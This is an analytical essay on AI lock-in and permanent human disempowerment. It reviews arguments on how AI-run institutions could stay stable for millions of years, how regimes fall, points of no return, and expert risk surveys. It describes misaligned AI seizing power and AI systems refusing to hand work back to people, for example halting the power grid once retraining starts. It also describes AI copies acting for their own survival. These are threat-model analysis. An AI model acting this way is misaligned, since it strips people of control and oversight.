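Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future has been uncertain and the range of likely outcomes then narrows sharply. Human extinction is one example. The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a point at which key features of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it depends on who is meant to be able to change them. For example, an AI system built to dislike a certain reform might be able to carry it out but never do so.

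Humans could lose control permanently even if the world kept changing in every other way. AI systems might change their goals every decade, fight wars and replace one another without ever handing power back to people. Human governments have risen and fallen for thousands of years, but power has always passed to other humans and never to chimpanzees. The claim that humans would never regain control therefore assumes much less than the claim that one set of values would rule forever, and many good objections to lock-in apply only to the claim about values.

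The comparison with chimpanzees somewhat understates humans' chances of regaining control. Chimpanzees have never governed anything and couldn't run a state if they gained control of one. People who had lost control would still have records of how they used to govern and, for a few decades, memories of it.

### How stable a regime would have to be

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year. Its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, which is one half when *p* is about 0.69/*T*. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a yearly chance of falling no higher than about 7 in 10 million.

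No regime in history has lasted anywhere near this long. Finnveden and colleagues mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century. The table adds some longer-lived states and gives the constant yearly risk of ending that would produce each lifetime on average.

| Regime | Approximate lifetime | Yearly chance of falling | Multiple of the million-year limit |
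|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 12 years | 8% | 120,000 |
| Soviet Union | 69 years | 1.4% | 21,000 |
| Aztec empire | 100 years | 1% | 14,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 620 years | 0.16% | 2,300 |
| Republic of Venice | 1,100 years | 0.09% | 1,300 |

These figures are very rough, because how long one regime lasted is weak evidence about the risk it faced. But even Venice would have had to be more than a thousand times safer than it was.

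A million years is also a far stricter standard than most people would care about. A regime has an even chance of lasting a century if its yearly risk of losing power is about 0.7%, and an even chance of lasting a thousand years if that risk is about 0.07%. Venice came close to the thousand-year standard without AI. If AI systems ruled for that long, some 30 or 40 generations of people would live without any say in what happened, and it might be little comfort to them that the arrangement would eventually end.

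The yearly risk could also fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could start out stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to secure the next few centuries. If the risk started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth every year, the risks of all future years would add up to 20%, and the regime would have about an 82% chance of never falling. At a constant 1%, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

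AI could also raise the risk that a regime falls. If politics and technology moved 100 times faster, a regime with a 1% chance of falling each year at today's pace would instead have a 63% chance. Finnveden and colleagues see this as one reason leaders would want lock-in. Without much more stable institutions, human rulers might lose power within their natural lifespans, or even die early.

### How an institution could last

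The argument that AI could make institutions last for millions of years has four steps:

1. People or AI systems can store a complicated goal exactly, together with a mind that can interpret it.
2. Error correction and distant copies can preserve the goal almost indefinitely.
3. AI systems that share the goal can do all the institution's work.
4. If the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, it can stop anyone else from disrupting it.

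Written rules preserve goals badly because they leave gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, either uploaded humans or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. When a difficult case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it.

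Computers can keep such a mind intact because they store information as discrete symbols, which they can copy perfectly and compare. Suppose each copy of a symbol has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and the computer corrects the symbol to match the majority of copies. The chance of a mistake is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in two billion with 11.

This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the copies have to be far apart. If each site has a 1% chance of destruction each year, and the surviving sites always rebuild the lost ones, the chance that four sites fail in the same year is one in 100 million. That is well under the limit for lasting a million years.

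Global disasters are a harder test. Ord puts the risk that natural disasters will destroy humanity, or permanently end civilisation, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. That is roughly one in a million per year, which is slightly too high to give civilisation an even chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI would be much tougher than people. The largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust, which stops crops from growing. AI systems don't eat, and could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

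The third step requires alignment, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version. The AI would only need roughly human ability, and a dominant institution could check its systems with slow, expensive methods because it could ban cheaper, unsafe systems. If people don't solve alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. They don't discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

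An AI that seized power because nobody had solved alignment would have to solve it before it could safely build a more capable successor. It could rely on exact copies of itself instead, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind might come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. Copies of an AI that wanted its own survival could come into conflict in the same way. So humans might never get their position back, even if the AI that took it soon lost power to another.

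The fourth step assumes something close to Bostrom's singleton, a single highest authority that could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or one AI system. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so people could hurt it only by attacking it, not by going on strike. If it had 100 loyal AI systems for every person, it could give each person a full-time observer using just 1% of them. Finnveden and colleagues think that much surveillance would be far more than necessary, since the authority would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its reach.

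A singleton could also preserve human dominance. It could prevent revolutions while still letting people change its policies by voting, and its founders could permanently task it with protecting that vote. The same techniques that could keep humans out of power for a million years could therefore keep them in power, if humans built the singleton first and the AI systems actually obeyed the voters.

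Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident that goals could be stored and disruption prevented, but less confident that AI systems could be kept loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens.

They also give a simple reason to expect lock-in eventually. A society can lock itself in at any time, but it can't easily get out afterwards. Even if the chance of lock-in were only 0.1% a year, it would be more likely than not to happen within about 700 years. This argument is persuasive if the chance really stays above zero. But a society could adopt strong protections against lock-in, which would themselves be a limited and perhaps desirable kind of lock-in.

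### What used to bring regimes down

Past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI. The examples in the table come from Finnveden and colleagues.

| Cause of change | Historical example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that fail |
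| Foreign intervention | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany; Spanish conquerors and their local allies defeated the Aztecs | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could control new inventions or forbid them |
| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers joined a revolt or refused to stop it | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

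Outsiders can also destabilise a regime without invading it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A singleton would have no neighbours, so it would not face these pressures.

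It isn't clear how much any one of these causes matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But in an analysis cited by Finnveden and colleagues, Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a new dictator may change a country's ideology a great deal, even though most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age.

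Sandberg's result weakens arguments for permanence that rest on removing a single cause of collapse. If a regime faces a 1% yearly risk from its leader's death, 1% from coups and 1% from foreign enemies, removing the first risk raises the regime's expected lifetime only from about 33 years to 50. To last a million years, it would have to nearly eliminate every cause, including any that nobody has thought of.

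### Rivals, drift and unforeseen shocks

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational change, natural disruption and governments' limited ability to monitor their people. He is much less sure that it could remove competition, because a government with complete control at home could still face an attack from outside.

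Karnofsky gives several ways competition might end. A group that automated science a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and conquer the rest. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't claim to know whether any of this will happen. An agreement to divide the galaxy would also face the commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could overcome it by jointly designing AI systems to enforce their compromise, though each would have to be sure that the others hadn't tampered with the design.

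Continued competition would make the world less predictable, but it might not help people much. Rival AI powers could look for human allies, as France supported the American colonists to weaken Britain. But the colonists had an army and controlled a lot of territory, and people who had neither might be of no use to either side. Competition could also have a predictable outcome, since Karnofsky thinks it might fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working minds.

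An AI system's goals could drift even without rivals. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but it doesn't prevent changes that a system makes by working correctly. A system has to learn about the world to be useful, and its goals may be mixed up with what it learns, as they seem to be in people, so learning could change them. For example, an institution might use AI systems to protect human life. As people get implants and upload their minds, the systems would have to decide what counts as human, and they could end up protecting something the founders wouldn't have recognised as human.

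Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among copies that had learned the facts in different orders. These precautions would work well against random drift, which would be unlikely to affect most copies in the same way, but less well against an argument that convinced every copy that heard it.

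For that case, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could prevent its systems from hearing the argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all technological and social change. This might keep its goals fixed for a very long time, but it would be risky for any institution with a rival, because the rival could keep improving its weapons. Competition and drift are therefore more worrying together than either is alone, since an institution with rivals has to keep learning and can't safely prevent drift by halting change.

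The possibility of unforeseen shocks is the hardest objection to assess. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Identical systems may also share the same hidden flaw, which would undermine the calculation that assumes independent copies. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on the same day, even though they were spread around the world.

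Doubts of this kind should lower confidence in lock-in, but not to zero. A 50% chance that the argument contains a mistake applies once, rather than as a new 50% risk of collapse each year. The institution might survive for millions of years if the argument is sound, or fall within centuries if it isn't, and people living under it would struggle to tell which was true. If they began with even odds between a regime that could never fall and one with a 1% yearly risk of collapse, then after a century without a collapse they should put the probability that it was permanent at only 73%.

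Karnofsky thinks most of his case holds even without lock-in. AI could still bring about a world in which humans are "no longer the main force in world events", followed by billions of years of unpredictable change. He calls one possible future "true dynamism" and suggests that somebody might have to protect it deliberately from lock-in and unchecked competition. Even that future wouldn't necessarily return control to people, because the minds changing the world might all be artificial.

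### Points of no return without a singleton

Gradual disempowerment could become permanent even if no singleton formed and nobody wanted to rule. People will have passed the point of no return once they could not regain control even if nearly all of them tried together, and this could happen many years before anyone noticed.

The shift to farming may be the best historical precedent for a change that became irreversible. No world government forced people to give up hunting and gathering, and some groups went back to it. But the world probably had no more than about ten million people before farming, and wild food could never support the eight billion alive today, so humanity as a whole couldn't return to foraging without mass starvation. The shift became irreversible at some point in the last 10,000 years, and nobody alive then could have identified when.

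To take a task back from AI, people need the skills to do it, institutions that can make and enforce the decision, and some way to manage without AI while they rebuild. Suppose a country has 100,000 people who can run its power grid without AI, and needs 20,000 of them to do it. If it stops training new ones, and half of those who remain retire or lose the skill every ten years, it will have too few after about 23 years.

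Whether this is a point of no return depends on what the AI systems do. If they keep the grid running, the country can still recover. If each expert can train ten others in five years, 2,000 experts are enough to restore the workforce, and the country has that many until about year 56. But if the AI systems stop work as soon as the training starts, the country has to survive five years without reliable electricity. With three months' reserves of food and fuel, it almost certainly can't. The deadline, which passes without any visible sign in either case, is then year 23 instead of year 56.

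Cooperative AI could give people much longer to relearn lost skills, because it could teach them from perfect records long after the last human expert had died. Lost skills alone probably can't make disempowerment permanent, but they do when AI systems, or whoever controls them, would rather not give the work back to people.

Institutions can decay in a similar way. A parliament that relied on its AI systems to draft, deliver and enforce the order to switch them off would need their cooperation to carry it out.

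Countries could also be unable to return decisions to humans even while their people kept the skills to make them. A country that did so alone could lose its export markets, or a war, to neighbours that still relied on AI. Each country might therefore stay dependent on AI even though all of them would prefer not to. Agreeing to change together would become harder as they relied more on AI systems to negotiate for them and inspect each other's data centres.

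A loss of this kind would be easier to reverse than one that a singleton guarded, because nobody would be working to preserve it and an agreement or a technical surprise might end it. It could also happen much more easily, since it wouldn't require anyone to win a war, solve alignment or agree on a goal for the next million years. A technical surprise wouldn't always help people, even if it freed them from AI. If a solar storm disabled most of the world's AI systems after people had lost the ability to feed themselves without them, people would starve.

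### What experts expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In recent rounds, it has asked them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In September 2026, it published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers from December 2024.

The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round, held in 2023, in which 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version quoted above. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according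 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to give round numbers in surveys like this, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

The sample also has limits. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face.

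Small changes in wording can greatly affect such answers. Researchers in the latest survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about occupations instead, they gave the same chance that all of them could be automated by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of people who are unusually optimistic about AI's potential.

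Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question and reports critics' view that speculation about distant disasters draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey asked about similar outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't show that researchers are good at predicting an event that has never happened.

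Survey results depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In the study of a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question beforehand, giving a median between 40% and 60% and a mean of 50.5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, and the question also referred to "unimpeded" AI development.

Other published estimates differ in what they predict and by when. The first figure in the table comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The others come from notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026).

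| Source of estimate | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

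The estimates differ more than they seem to because they cover different periods. If the probability is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Williams's figure also assumes that nobody slows down. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about the race between AI companies.

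All four estimates are about extinction, so they leave out futures in which people survive without power. Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher, came closer to addressing permanence that month when he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Because he was describing a catastrophe, his warning doesn't cover a future in which people live comfortably but can never end their dependence.

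Asking AI models adds very little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The overall result matched the researchers' latest median, but Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

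The AI Impacts question also groups together outcomes that affect human dominance differently. A researcher who expected people to live comfortably under AI forever might answer 0%, because that future isn't as severe as extinction. Another who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic might answer 20%, even without expecting AI systems to gain any control. The 10% median is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the chance that humans permanently lose their dominance.

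Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was more specifically about permanent disempowerment, but it still began with a visible disaster. A survey about permanence would need to ask how likely humans are to lose control by a given date, whether or not anyone is harmed, and then how likely they would be to regain it within the following century.
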